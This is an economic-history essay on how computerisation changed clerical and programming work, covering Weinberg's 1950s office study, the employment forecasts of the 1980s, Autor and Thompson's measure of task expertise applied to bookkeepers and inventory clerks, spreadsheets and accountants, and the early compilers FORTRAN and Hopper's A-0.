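### Older workers and the new jobs

Employees aged 45 and over were more secure than their younger colleagues. None of them was among the nine people laid off, and two-thirds were still in the same position a year later. Seniority rules protected them in the seven offices with unions, and most of the other companies had promised that nobody would lose a job because of the computer.

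They were much less likely to get a job on the computer itself. Only six of the 644 moved to the computer unit, and no office hired anyone over 45 from outside for computer work. Personnel officials often described older people as "slower to learn". But Weinberg found several who had done well, including a 46-year-old woman with 30 years at an insurance company, who went from procedure analyst at $128 a week to senior programmer at $180.

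The 20 offices created 915 computer jobs, about 70 per cent of them in planning and programming. These jobs were at or near the top of the office pay scale, and four out of five people who transferred into them rose a grade. Only 52 people moved into these jobs from work the computer had taken over, less than 2 per cent of the affected staff. By comparison, 6 to 8 per cent of the Army's human computers became ENIAC's first programmers. Most of the 52 had been doing administrative, accounting or tabulating-machine work rather than routine clerical tasks.

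The companies chose people for the computer jobs from their whole office staff, usually with an aptitude test. They mostly wanted men between 25 and 34 who had some college education and had worked in accounting or the analysis of office procedures. Men outnumbered women by eight to one in the new jobs, though women were a slight majority in the affected units. About 42 per cent of the computer staff had college degrees, compared with 7 per cent of those in the affected units. More computer jobs would have helped some clerks, but these hiring standards would still have excluded most of them.

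The computer also needed keypunch operators, who read figures from paper documents and typed them on a machine that punched holes in cards. Weinberg did not count these operators among the 915. One company trained 18 routine clerks as keypunch operators in a week, whereas programmers took a course of at least four weeks and then learned on the job for months. Keypunching was the easiest of the new jobs for an ordinary clerk to get, and it paid less than programming.

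### Predictions of displacement and thirty years of growth

*Technological change and employment*, Mark's 1987 review of BLS research, reports that when companies began to use computers in the mid-1950s, some experts predicted that many clerks would lose their jobs and that millions of people would have fewer job openings. Mark does not name these experts or give their dates and figures, so nobody can check their predictions exactly. Clerical employment kept rising instead, nearly tripling between 1950 and 1980 and doubling between 1960 and 1980 alone, according to Hunt and Hunt's census figures.

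| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers | 6.9 million | 9.6 million | 13.9 million | 19.1 million |
| Share of all employment | 12.0% | 14.8% | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| Secretaries | 1,006,000 | 1,539,000 | 2,876,000 | 4,058,000 |
| Keypunch operators | 75,000 | 169,000 | 290,000 | 382,000 |
| Computer operators | 900 | 2,000 | 125,000 | 392,000 |
| Tabulating-machine operators | 10,000 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
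| Stenographers | 429,000 | 283,000 | 136,000 | 92,000 |

Some clerical occupations did collapse. The number of tabulating-machine operators, who ran the punched-card equipment that computers replaced most directly, almost tripled in the 1950s and then fell by nearly 90%. Stenographers declined because managers began to use dictation machines. Neither loss was large enough to show in the total.

Clerical employment had been rising since long before computers, from one worker in 20 in 1910 to one in eight in 1950, according to Weinberg. Insurance, banking and government, which employ many clerks, were growing, and companies were keeping more records for each thing they made or sold. The growth after 1954 is therefore evidence that computers did not quickly reduce clerical employment, but only weak evidence that they increased it.

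Computers probably did add to the paperwork. Eight of Weinberg's offices had begun to produce information that was previously too expensive to collect. One insurer cut the time needed for a report on its agencies by 80 per cent, then issued it every month instead of every quarter. At that rate, the monthly reports took 60 per cent of the time the quarterly ones had, so the extra reports used up half of the possible saving. Hunt and Hunt believed that demand for office output was highly elastic, but they knew of no formal estimate.

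Manual data entry explains little of the growth in clerical jobs between 1950 and 1980. Keypunch and computer operators together increased by about 700,000, only 6 per cent of the 12.2 million clerical jobs added, while secretaries accounted for a quarter. The computer greatly increased demand for keypunch operators, whom Mark lists among the new occupations it created, but 75,000 of them were already preparing cards for the older tabulating machines in 1950.

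The slow spread of computers mattered more. In early 1959 the United States had only about 2,000 electronic computers of all sizes, many of them used for scientific work. Hunt and Hunt cite industry figures showing that customers bought about 1,800 mainframes (large central computers) in 1960 and 5,700 in 1970. These machines handled large batches of identical records and did little to help a secretary type a letter. Mark points out that even in 1980, more people kept books by hand than worked in all the computer occupations combined.

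### The forecasts of the 1980s

Word processors and personal computers revived the old fear that machines would replace clerks, and for the first time economists made detailed forecasts of which clerical jobs would disappear. Hunt and Hunt compared four of these forecasts in 1986. The outcome was not yet known, so they criticized the forecasts' methods.

In 1984, Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin at New York University made the most ambitious forecast. They used an input-output model, a set of tables that record what each industry buys from the others and how many workers of each kind it employs per unit of output, and changed the tables to allow for computers. They assumed that a word processor would save 80 per cent of the labour of typing, although other studies they cited had found savings of between 20 and 50 per cent. They also assumed that 70 per cent of typists would have a word processor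 by 1990 and that easier typing would not lead anyone to ask for more drafts. They kept total demand at the level the BLS had forecast, which did not include these productivity gains.

On these assumptions, the model projected 17.8 million clerical workers in 1995, slightly fewer than in 1982, while total employment grew by a third. It also gave the odd result that jobs for farmers and farm workers would rise by 46 per cent after decades of decline, because it allowed for no productivity gains except from computers.

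J. David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech asked small panels of experts what technology would do to banks and insurers by 2000. They expected optical scanning and speech recognition to be widespread by 1992, artificial intelligence to follow, and software that writes itself by 1998. Clerical employment in banking was forecast to rise from 1.1 million in 1980 to 1.26 million in 1990, then drop to 824,000 by 2000.

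The forecast assumed that demand for banking would follow its past trend in a straight line, however much cheaper banking became. It also assumed that every kind of clerk would lose about the same share of work, with each task taking between 39 and 47 per cent of its 1980 time by 2000. Recent experience contradicted this second assumption. Between 1970 and 1978, computer operators' share of banking jobs had more than doubled, while telephone operators' share had fallen by 60 per cent.

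The two forecasts that stayed closer to past trends were milder. Matthew Drennan extended the trends of the 1970s in six office industries and expected clerical jobs there to grow 34 per cent between 1978 and 1990, compared with 45 per cent for all jobs. The BLS expected clerical jobs in the whole economy to grow slightly more slowly than average until 1995, but did not publish why it raised its forecasts for some occupations and lowered them for others.

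Hunt and Hunt preferred forecasts of this kind. They argued that the pessimists had assumed firms would achieve in practice whatever a machine could do in principle, ignored the cost of software and training, and left out the extra work that cheaper processing encourages. They wrote that "the employment apocalypse is always just ahead". They forecast that clerical jobs would grow at an average rate or slightly below it, and thought an absolute fall in the foreseeable future extremely unlikely.

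The later record is unkind to both sides. According to NBER's *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of research by the economists Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe for the National Bureau of Economic Research, office and administrative jobs rose from less than 12 per cent of American employment in 1950 to a peak of about 17 per cent by 1980. By 2019 they were back at their 1950s share. (Hunt and Hunt's 19.6 per cent for 1980 is higher mainly because they also count cashiers.)

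Leontief and Duchin's figures imply that the clerical share of employment would fall from 16.8 to 12.4 per cent between 1982 and 1995. The share did fall by about that much, but over nearly four decades instead of 13 years. By contrast, Mark reported in 1987 that the BLS expected clerical jobs to keep growing at about the same rate as total employment. Total employment grew by roughly 60 per cent between 1980 and 2019, but the clerical share fell by almost a third, so the number of office workers can have been only slightly higher in 2019 than in 1980. Hunt and Hunt were right to doubt a sudden collapse, but "slightly below average" growth was far too optimistic beyond the ten years or so that they thought anyone could forecast.

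### Who lost when the share fell

Dillender and Forsythe studied 8 million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016 to see how office software changed the work that remained. When a firm began to ask for a particular kind of software in its advertisements for office staff, it also asked for more education and described a wider range of tasks. Employers kept old tasks such as typing and data entry, but combined them with research or management and gave the job to somebody with a degree.

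Office workers without degrees therefore faced lower demand even though the tasks they knew were still needed. Where local firms adopted more of the software, the pay advantage of graduates over non-graduates in office jobs grew by about 5 per cent. Wages for college-educated women in these jobs rose by more than 3 per cent on average. The researchers also found a modest positive effect on wages and employment in the local labour market as a whole. Such averages can rise while clerks who left school at 18 find fewer openings. Similarly, most of the grade rises in Weinberg's offices went to younger employees.

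### When a test would have misled

In 1959, five years after the earliest installation in Weinberg's study, an economist testing the prediction that computers destroy clerical jobs would have rejected it. Clerical employment was growing faster than the labour force, and unemployment among clerks was 3.7 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for all workers. The economist would have rejected the prediction more firmly in 1970, and even in 1980 the clerical share was at its highest ever.

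The decline would have been easier to foresee from evidence inside the offices than from national figures. The affected units Weinberg studied had already lost a quarter of their jobs within 18 months. This loss did not show in national figures because the units were a small part of office work and other clerical jobs were multiplying. As computers spread to more tasks, more office work came to resemble the work of those units.

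Another possible explanation for the delay is that mainframes never reduced clerical employment, and the decline began soon after a cheaper, more general machine, the personal computer, arrived. NBER attributes the clerical share's return to its 1950s level to the mass adoption of personal computers. Sales of microcomputers in the United States rose from about 5,000 in 1975 to more than 2 million in 1984. The clerical share stopped rising at about the same time, although a deep recession in 1981 and 1982 makes the exact turning point hard to date.

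The two readings have different implications for how long to wait. If the delay was the time one technology took to spread through the office, a few years of growth in an occupation prove little. If the personal computer was the real cause, job losses may follow fairly quickly once a tool is cheap and useful for most of an occupation's tasks. AI coding tools resemble the personal computer more than the mainframe, since a programmer can start using one without a $25,000 monthly rental or a three-year installation. But the evidence on programmers begins only in 2023, so it covers a shorter period than the 1959 test would have. A fall in hiring at the firms that use the tools most would be an earlier warning than a fall in the total number of programmers.

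## Bookkeepers and inventory clerks after 1980

Computers pushed some clerical occupations in opposite directions, which national totals for clerical work don't show. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Stock and inventory clerks checked goods against specifications, kept inventory records and worked out prices. Much of both jobs followed fixed rules and was easy to program, so computers took over a good deal of it. In *Expertise*, the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2025) used American census data to follow the two occupations for almost four decades. The hourly pay below is adjusted for inflation.

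| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980 inventory clerks earned 9 per cent more than bookkeepers, but by 2018 bookkeepers earned 46 per cent more than inventory clerks. Someone who considered only how much of each job a computer could do would have expected similar outcomes for both.

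### Which tasks the computer takes

Autor and Thompson's explanation depends on which tasks the machine takes. Their later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), describes how accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the inexpert tasks that most workers could do, and left bookkeepers the complicated reconciliations and the problem-solving. Handheld scanners and inventory systems took over inventory clerks' expert tasks, the tracking and pricing calculations that had needed training, and left them to count and stock shelves.

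The argument assumes that a person who can do a hard task can do every easier one, but not the reverse. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), an account of a talk by Autor, gives the example of an air traffic controller, who could do a crossing guard's job, though the guard could not direct aircraft. The argument also assumes that employers cannot easily split a job into its tasks. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for instance, because only the traveller knows the reason for each one. Whoever holds a job must therefore be able to do everything in it that a machine does not.

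Suppose an inventory job consists of counting boxes, which all of 100 workers can do, and calculating prices, which only the 40 most expert can do. The employer has to pay enough to attract those 40. When a scanner does the pricing, the other 60 qualify too. Employment rises as they enter, and pay falls toward the level of other work that anybody can do. Thompson thinks satellite navigation had a similar effect on taxi driving because it replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets. According to Stanford HAI, the number of taxi drivers rose by 249 per cent between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated.

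Suppose a bookkeeping job involves adding columns, which 80 of the 100 can do, and reconciling accounts, which only 30 can do. If software takes over the adding, each bookkeeper can reconcile more accounts. Her pay rises because she is worth more to an employer and no one new has become qualified to compete with her.

It is less obvious why the number of bookkeepers should fall, since the 30 people who qualified before still qualify. In Autor and Thompson's model, employment in such an occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. Autor's slides for a course at MIT (2026) likewise give the expected effect on employment as flat or downward. For the number of qualified people to shrink, the tasks must have been less tightly bundled than the model assumes, which is plausible for bookkeeping. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting,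 and Auditing Clerks* still describes jobs ranging from "full-charge" bookkeepers, who keep an organisation's entire books, to beginners who enter transactions and add up accounts. Once software did the entering and adding, a clerk who could do nothing else no longer qualified for any job in the occupation.

Looking at pay and employment together therefore tests the idea. If employers simply need fewer workers, jobs and pay should both fall. If fewer people can do the work, jobs fall but pay rises, as happened to bookkeepers. If more people can do it, jobs rise and pay falls, as happened to inventory clerks.

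### Reading expertise from vocabulary

Two occupations are too few to prove much, so Autor and Thompson extended the comparison to 303 occupations covering civilian employment in the United States. They used the words in official job descriptions to measure how expert each task is, so that the measure would not rely on pay.

Specialists invent short words for things they discuss often. Economists say "elasticity" to each other, but to a stranger they would have to explain it as a percentage change in one thing caused by a percentage change in another. If a job cannot be described without such words, it probably involves specialised work. To indicate expertise, a word must be both rare and tied to a particular field. "Pernicious" is rare, but it appears in literature, law and medicine, so it does not indicate expertise in any one field.

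The scores came from a 1995 guide to word frequency, based on 60,000 samples of text that American students read. On its logarithmic scale, a word that scores ten points lower is about ten times rarer, so "luminance" (30.5) is about a thousand times rarer than "color" (61.0). Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that rarer words counted as more expert, averaged the words in each task and then averaged the tasks in each occupation. They expressed the result in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread between occupations. Proofreaders, at −0.41, are a quarter of the way up the ranking, and electricians, at 0.91, are three-quarters of the way up.

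The method makes some mistakes. "Mop" looks like a technical term because it seldom appears in schoolbooks, so the researchers adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds. Executives score too low because their listed duties are vague ("prepare plans"). Even so, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher for expertise paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. After allowing for workers' education, the differences were about 14 and 17 per cent, so the scores capture something that employers pay for beyond schooling.

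To find out how jobs had changed, the researchers compared the Labor Department's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. Because the two sets almost never describe the same task in the same words, the researchers used a language model to convert each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for descriptions with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as kept by the occupation if it had a close match in 2018, and as lost if it didn't. A 2018 task without a 1977 match counted as new. They chose the cut-off for a match after checking 600 pairs by hand.

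File clerks show how the arithmetic works. Their tasks in 1977 had an average score of 0.22. About 13 per cent of those tasks later disappeared, including operating a keypunch, and the lost tasks had an average of −1.55. Losing them raised the occupation's average by the share lost times the gap:

0.13 × (0.22 + 1.55) = 0.23.

New tasks, such as typing file numbers into a computer, made up 5 per cent of the 2018 list but scored so low that they reduced the average by 0.28. The occupation's expertise therefore hardly changed overall, even though its equipment changed.

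### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

Across the 303 occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in expertise between 1980 and 2018 went with about 18 per cent higher pay. But a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade went with about 5 per cent lower employment at the end of the decade. Separately, occupations whose number of tasks grew by 10 per cent had 3.3 per cent higher pay and about 14 per cent more workers. Expertise therefore differs from the amount of work, which moves pay and employment in the same direction. The link between expertise and employment comes mostly from tasks that occupations lost, because the estimates for new tasks are too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

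These are correlations, and an occupation might have come to require more expertise for reasons unrelated to computers. Autor and Thompson therefore predicted changes in expertise from the 1977 descriptions alone. They had another language model sort tasks into abstract, manual and routine ones, with routine tasks being those that follow explicit rules. About half of all tasks were routine in 1977, and less than a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would change if all its routine tasks from 1977 disappeared. Pay later rose, relative to other occupations, in those predicted to gain expertise, and fell in those predicted to lose it.

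This stronger test supports the claim about pay much better than the claim about employment. Among the 300 occupations in the test, predicted expertise had no measurable effect on employment. A clear effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson removed four occupations that had collapsed: telephone operators, office-machine operators, textile-machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. They acknowledge that these cases conflict with their model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks no machine can do. They had already left out typists, bank tellers and postal carriers because the sorting classed all of these workers' tasks as routine, leaving none from which to calculate an average.

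The framework therefore applies to occupations that survive automation. It is of little use for workers whose tasks are nearly all automated, as happened to the adders at the Mathematical Tables Project and the comptometer operators. Anyone who uses it to forecast an occupation's future has already assumed that people will keep part of the work.

The effects are also modest. Taken alone, changes in expertise account for 3 or 4 per cent of the differences between occupations in pay growth and about 2 per cent of those in employment growth. Total American employment grew by roughly 60 per cent, while the number of bookkeepers fell by a third over almost the same years. For expertise alone to produce that gap at the estimated rate, the bookkeepers' score would have had to rise by more than one standard deviation, whereas the average score of clerical occupations rose by about 0.12. Errors in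 the scores probably make the estimated effect too small, but they would have to be very large to make up the difference.

The 39 per cent rise in bookkeepers' pay compares with average real increases of about a quarter for all workers, 16 per cent for clerical workers and 40 per cent for women, by Autor and Thompson's figures. Women made up 86.5 per cent of bookkeeping clerks in 2024, according to Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*. Bookkeepers' pay grew much faster than that of other clerks, but only kept pace with that of women in general, many of whom had moved into better-paid occupations.

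### Why there are fewer bookkeepers

Another possible explanation is that businesses need only so much bookkeeping, so software that lets each clerk do more reduces the number of clerks even when plenty of qualified people want the job. Autor and Thompson call this a plausible alternative in a footnote to *Expertise*. Their model excludes it by assuming a demand elasticity above 1 for every occupation's output, so a relative fall in employment has to come from a shortage of qualified workers.

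The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains the continuing decline in the rival way. It expects bookkeeping jobs to fall from 1,613,400 in 2024 to 1,519,100 in 2034 because fewer employees will be able to do the same amount of work. (The Bureau counts jobs rather than people, so its figure for 2024 is not comparable with the 1.62 million bookkeepers of 1980. Data USA counts 1.17 million people in the occupation in 2024.)

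Weak demand would normally hold pay down, but average pay can rise without anybody getting a raise. If 32 of 100 bookkeepers earn $8 an hour and the other 68 earn $15.50, the average is $13.10. If the 32 leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises 18 per cent to $15.50. Autor and Thompson looked for this effect across all their occupations. They found signs that both the mix of workers and the pay for the same worker had changed, but could not measure either precisely enough to separate them. The NBER summary reports that firms adopting office software asked for more education, which fits both explanations.

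Census averages for whole occupations cannot show whether bookkeeping expertise became scarce or demand for bookkeeping was saturated. Records of individual careers would help. If expertise became scarce, a clerk who could already reconcile accounts in 1980 should have gained more over the following years than similar women in other offices. If demand was saturated, some clerks like her would have lost their jobs or left the occupation despite being fully qualified. Data on vacancies would also help, since a shortage should have kept skilled bookkeeping posts open for longer and pushed employers to train people. The most direct evidence would be the elasticity of demand for bookkeeping. An economist could compare firms that bought accounting software early with similar firms that bought it late, and check whether the early buyers had more bookkeeping done in proportion to the saving.

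A larger pool of qualified workers explains why employment of inventory clerks rose while their pay fell by 13 per cent, even though average pay in production and transport jobs hardly changed. Online shopping greatly increased the need for warehouse staff, and Amazon became the second-largest private employer in the United States, but higher demand alone should have raised pay as well as employment.

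Automation's effect on an occupation can also reverse. In 2013 an undercover worker at Amazon said of the staff, "we don't think for ourselves", because the system made the decisions. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which would take over the lifting and carrying. Autor and Thompson expect that the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer, much as bookkeeping jobs did.

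### The spreadsheet and the accountant

Accountants, who rank above bookkeepers and usually have a degree, also spent much of their time on arithmetic. Their spreadsheets were ruled paper, with a row for each kind of income or cost and a column for each period. A small plan for a shop shows the difficulty. Sales start at $100,000 a quarter and grow 10 per cent each quarter, goods cost 60 per cent of sales, and rent is $20,000.

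| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100,000 | 110,000 | 121,000 | 133,100 | 464,100 |
| Goods | 60,000 | 66,000 | 72,600 | 79,860 | 278,460 |
| Rent | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Profit | 20,000 | 24,000 | 28,400 | 33,240 | 105,640 |

If the owner asks what happens when sales grow by only 5 per cent, 12 of the 20 numbers change, and somebody has to erase, recalculate and check each one. Real plans were far bigger, and totals from one sheet fed into others. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant in the 1970s, said that a single change could take a day (Goldstein, 2015, *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*).

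Dan Bricklin thought of a remedy in 1978 while he was a student at Harvard Business School. In the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), he recalled writing a BASIC program for a class project, only to find that a friend with a programmable calculator had the answer long before he did. Ordinary programming was too slow for questions that came up in the middle of a discussion. He and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet for personal computers, which went on sale in October 1979. Each cell in its grid has a name and can hold a formula that refers to other cells. In the shop's plan, the cell for second-quarter sales holds first-quarter sales multiplied by one plus the growth rate. Changing the growth rate from 10 to 5 percent updates all 12 numbers at once, and the annual profit becomes $92,405.

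Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, told Levy (*A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, 1984) how much time spreadsheets saved him. When a client asked what would happen if an interest rate rose from 15 to 18 per cent, he used to need 20 hours to work out the answer. With a spreadsheet he needed 15 minutes, so clients would have had to ask 80 times as many such questions to fill the same hours.

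Clients did ask for much more. Before spreadsheets, Frankston told Levy, people "would have taken a guess", but now they felt obliged to do the calculations. Sneider built a model for a client who was thinking of paying $12 million for an artificial-turf factory. It let them change the mortgage rate, the wages or the number of production lines and see the result. Choosing what to vary and judging whether the assumptions were sensible took an accountant's training. Levy reports that a Texas oil and gas company fired several executives in 1984 after a faulty spreadsheet contributed to a loss of millions of dollars.

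People outside accounting did some of the extra work. At Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company, the chief financial officer could not get some figures from his own experts, so he took home an Apple computer and VisiCalc for a weekend and produced them himself. Schmidt expects restaurant owners and teachers to use AI in the same way to make their own software. The accounting profession still grew. According to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, the radio programme Planet Money counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980, and 600,000 more accountants. Total employment also grew a great deal, so some of those additional accountants would have found jobs without spreadsheets.

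Software other than spreadsheets also caused much of the fall in bookkeeping jobs in this count. Spreadsheets are good for testing plans, but businesses use accounting packages to record every sale and payment. The fall of 400,000 does not mean that employers dismissed that many people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 170,000 openings for bookkeeping clerks every year as people retire or change occupation, while the total number of jobs falls by about 9,400 a year. Employers can reduce the total by that amount by leaving roughly one vacancy in twenty unfilled.

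The two occupations are almost the same size, according to current figures. The figures for accountants come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*.

| | Jobs in 2024 | Median yearly pay | Projected change by 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,613,400 | $49,210 | −6% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 | $81,680 | +5% |

Financial analysts, who work largely on the what-if questions that spreadsheets made easy to answer, had median pay of $101,910. Their employment numbers are harder to compare because a tally credited to Morgan Stanley combines them with financial managers. That group grew from 600,000 in 1987 to 1.5 million in 2000, while the number of accountants rose from 1.3 million to 1.5 million. Those were also boom years for finance, so spreadsheets can explain only part of the growth.

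A bookkeeper who lost her job to software could not move straight into one of the new accounting jobs, because accountants typically need a bachelor's degree and bookkeeping clerks typically have some college education but no degree. Some clerks move up through experience and further study, but the Bureau does not count how many.

Arithmetic was a supporting task for Sneider and Jackson, but it was the main skill of a clerk who only added up accounts. The same software therefore made the accountants' other skills more valuable and left such a clerk with few skills that employers would pay for. Autor and Thompson suggest that basic coding may similarly be an inexpert task for a senior software engineer and specialised expertise for a junior one.

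## How compilers automated part of programming

Programmers began to automate their own work in the early 1950s. Until then, they wrote every instruction in the computer's numerical code. A compiler translates code in a language people find readable into machine instructions. By late 1958, IBM's FORTRAN compiler was producing more than half of the instructions for the company's large 704 computers, yet the number of American programmers kept growing for decades. People who expect AI to create programming jobs often cite this history. For example, Terrible Software's *We've Been Here Before* recounts that COBOL unsettled programmers in the late 1950s and then increased the demand for them. The post gives no figures, and compilers were only one of several changes at the time.

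### Planners and coders

In the late 1940s Herman Goldstine, who had helped lead the Army's human computing, and John von Neumann divided programming into stages. A mathematician first turned the problem into a procedure. Coding then took three stages: drawing a flow diagram of the steps, writing the instructions for each box in the diagram, and assigning memory locations. Goldstine and von Neumann expected writing the instructions to become "a perfectly routine operation" for anyone with moderate experience. *The Myth of the Coder* (Bullynck and De Mol, 2023) traces the scheme to the Army's hand calculation of firing tables, in which human computers followed printed sheets that specified which numbers to look up, add and subtract.

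Bullynck and De Mol found hardly any workplaces that divided the work as histories of the period often describe, between a programmer who planned and a lowly coder who translated the plan into machine instructions. In 1949 the company that built UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, had planned to separate the two jobs, but two years later one of its staff told a conference, "We do not distinguish between programmers and coders." At a 1954 MIT summer course, only eight of more than 50 participants said their groups made the distinction, and only Douglas Aircraft kept to it strictly. In 1959 the Labor Department listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing, and none of them was a coder in this sense.

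The word "coder" spread largely through Grace Hopper, who ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department. Three 1955 articles by Hopper and her team contain 60 per cent of the uses of "coder" that Bullynck and De Mol counted in trade magazines between 1954 and 1960. Hopper was trying to sell compilers to people who doubted that a compiler could compete with a programmer. Bullynck and De Mol argue that compilers looked more attractive as a replacement for a separate worker who did routine work.

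If this account is right, compilers took over a task that most programmers did themselves, and few people lost their whole occupation as a result. In that case, the history of compilers is weak evidence about what happens to workers whose entire job a machine can do.

### From a formula to instructions

The formula A = B + C\*D, where the asterisk means "multiply", shows what a compiler does. A simple computer does its arithmetic in one working register, the accumulator, and needs four instructions for this formula. With B = 2, C = 3 and D = 4, they work as follows.

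| Instruction | Effect | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LOAD C | Copies C from memory | 3 |
| MULTIPLY D | Multiplies by D | 12 |
| ADD B | Adds B | 14 |
| STORE A | Copies the result into A's place in memory | 14 |

Without a compiler, the programmer had to pick a memory cell for each number and use the cells' addresses instead of letters in the instructions. The programmer also had to put the multiplication first, because adding B to C first would give 20 instead of 14.

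John Backus led the FORTRAN project at IBM. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) explain how their compiler put the operations in a formula in the right order. As it scanned the formula, it gave each operation a level number, which determined when that operation was carried out. For B + C\*D, the effect was the same as adding brackets to make B + (C\*D). The compiler also removed unnecessary work. Their formula for solving a quadratic equation contains B/2 twice, but the compiled program calculated it once. The program then squared the result by multiplying it by itself, which was faster than using the general routine for powers.

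### Hopper's compilers

Hopper, who programmed the Navy's Mark I computer at Harvard during the war, recalled in *Keynote Address* (1978) that programmers there copied useful pieces of code from each other's notebooks. They wrote each piece to start at line 0, so anyone who reused it had to add the new starting position to every address. They made mistakes in both the adding and the copying, where a handwritten B could become 13. Mark I did three additions a second, but the later UNIVAC did 3,000, and programmers could not write programs fast enough to keep it busy.

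Between October 1951 and May 1952 Hopper wrote a compiler called A-0 to do the copying and adding. The user listed the pieces of code required, with the locations of their inputs and results, and A-0 fetched them from a library, adjusted the addresses and joined them into a program. It could not translate a formula such as A = B + C\*D, but Hopper still wrote in her 1952 paper *The Education of a Computer* that "the compiling routine is the programmer" and that the human programmer could go back to being a mathematician. She expected programming to take hours instead of weeks. She took 200 copies of the paper to a conference in Pittsburgh and carried about 100 home again.

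Compilers were next developed for business users, few of whom thought in mathematical symbols. Hopper's team studied more than 500 data-processing programs and found that about 30 verbs covered most of what they did. In 1955 the team asked its managers to pay for a compiler that accepted English sentences. To show that the compiler would treat words only as patterns to match, the team also offered to run the same sample program in French and German. This alarmed the managers, and the team needed four months to convince them that the product would use only English. The result, FLOW-MATIC, became one of the main sources for COBOL.

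### FORTRAN and the priesthood

IBM paid for FORTRAN because programming was expensive. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, estimates that in 1954 a computing centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer. Finding errors took between a quarter and half of the computer's time. His team set out to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. They told customers in late 1954 that the compiler would take about six months, and finished it in April 1957.

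The 1957 paper describes a job for which a programmer, after a one-day course, wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong answers, but he traced the error to one of his statements and corrected it. He thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. At eight hours a day, that would make FORTRAN six times as fast, about what the team had hoped for. But the three days are his estimate, and the system's designers chose the example, as they point out.

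A saving of this size did not guarantee more work for programmers. According to the same paper, preparation made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving a problem on a large computer. If FORTRAN had cut all of that preparation to a fifth, the total cost of a $100 problem would have fallen to about $47. Customers would then have had to solve five times as many problems to keep the same number of programmers busy, which requires a demand elasticity of about 2.1. Computers were also becoming cheaper and faster, which made far more problems worth solving. The growth in programming jobs after 1957 is therefore weak evidence that cheaper programming was enough to create them.

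Many skilled programmers opposed the idea. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, calls them a "priesthood" who believed they guarded "skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They welcomed small aids that spared them clerical drudgery, he writes, but met plans to open programming to more people with "hostility and derision". This hostility hurt the reception of a compiler for algebraic formulas that J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. Backus found almost no mention of it in the literature of the next few years.

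The sceptics also had good reasons. Earlier systems made programs run five or ten times more slowly, on machines that cost as much as the staff, and their promoters had oversold them. Backus believed that programmers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten code. His team put most of its effort into speed, and resistance faded quickly once the compiler's code matched that of skilled programmers. By April 1958 more than half of 26 computing centres surveyed were using FORTRAN for most of their problems. This suggests that doubts about quality held programmers back more than fear for their jobs, although the account comes from Backus, who calls his own impressions "definitely biased".

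The often-quoted figure that FORTRAN produced more than half of the 704's instructions exaggerates how much programmers' work had changed. In the 1957 example, each FORTRAN statement produced 21 instructions. At that rate, programmers at a centre where half of the instructions came from FORTRAN would still have written 21 instructions by hand for every FORTRAN statement. Counting the problems solved gives a better idea of the change.

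### More programmers, less machine code

Programmers soon no longer generally needed to be fluent in machine code. The skill remained valuable to people who wrote compilers and, for a few years, to those who wanted extra speed. Until the early 1960s, about 20 centres used FORTRAN III, which let programmers mix machine instructions with FORTRAN statements. No wage figures show how far pay for the skill fell, so the evidence that it lost value is that most scientific programs no longer required it.

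Totals for programmers before 1970 are estimates, because the census had no categories for computer work until that year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology*. In *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* (2003), the historian Nathan Ensmenger describes an occupation that did not exist in 1945 and had at least 100,000 members by 1967, with pay rising fast. *Enumerating full-time programmers* used the 1970 census and wage surveys to estimate that there were 180,000 in 1973, well below earlier reports, and suggested that colleges reconsider whether so many programming courses were justified. The Current Population Survey, a government household survey, counted 443,000 computer programmers in 1983.

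These figures come from different methods, so the growth rates between them are rough, but the growth itself is clear. The 1973 figure also leaves out engineers and scientists who wrote FORTRAN as part of another job. Backus's team had wanted such people to write their own programs. In the 1950s and 1960s, the number of professional programmers grew along with the amount of programming done by people in other jobs.

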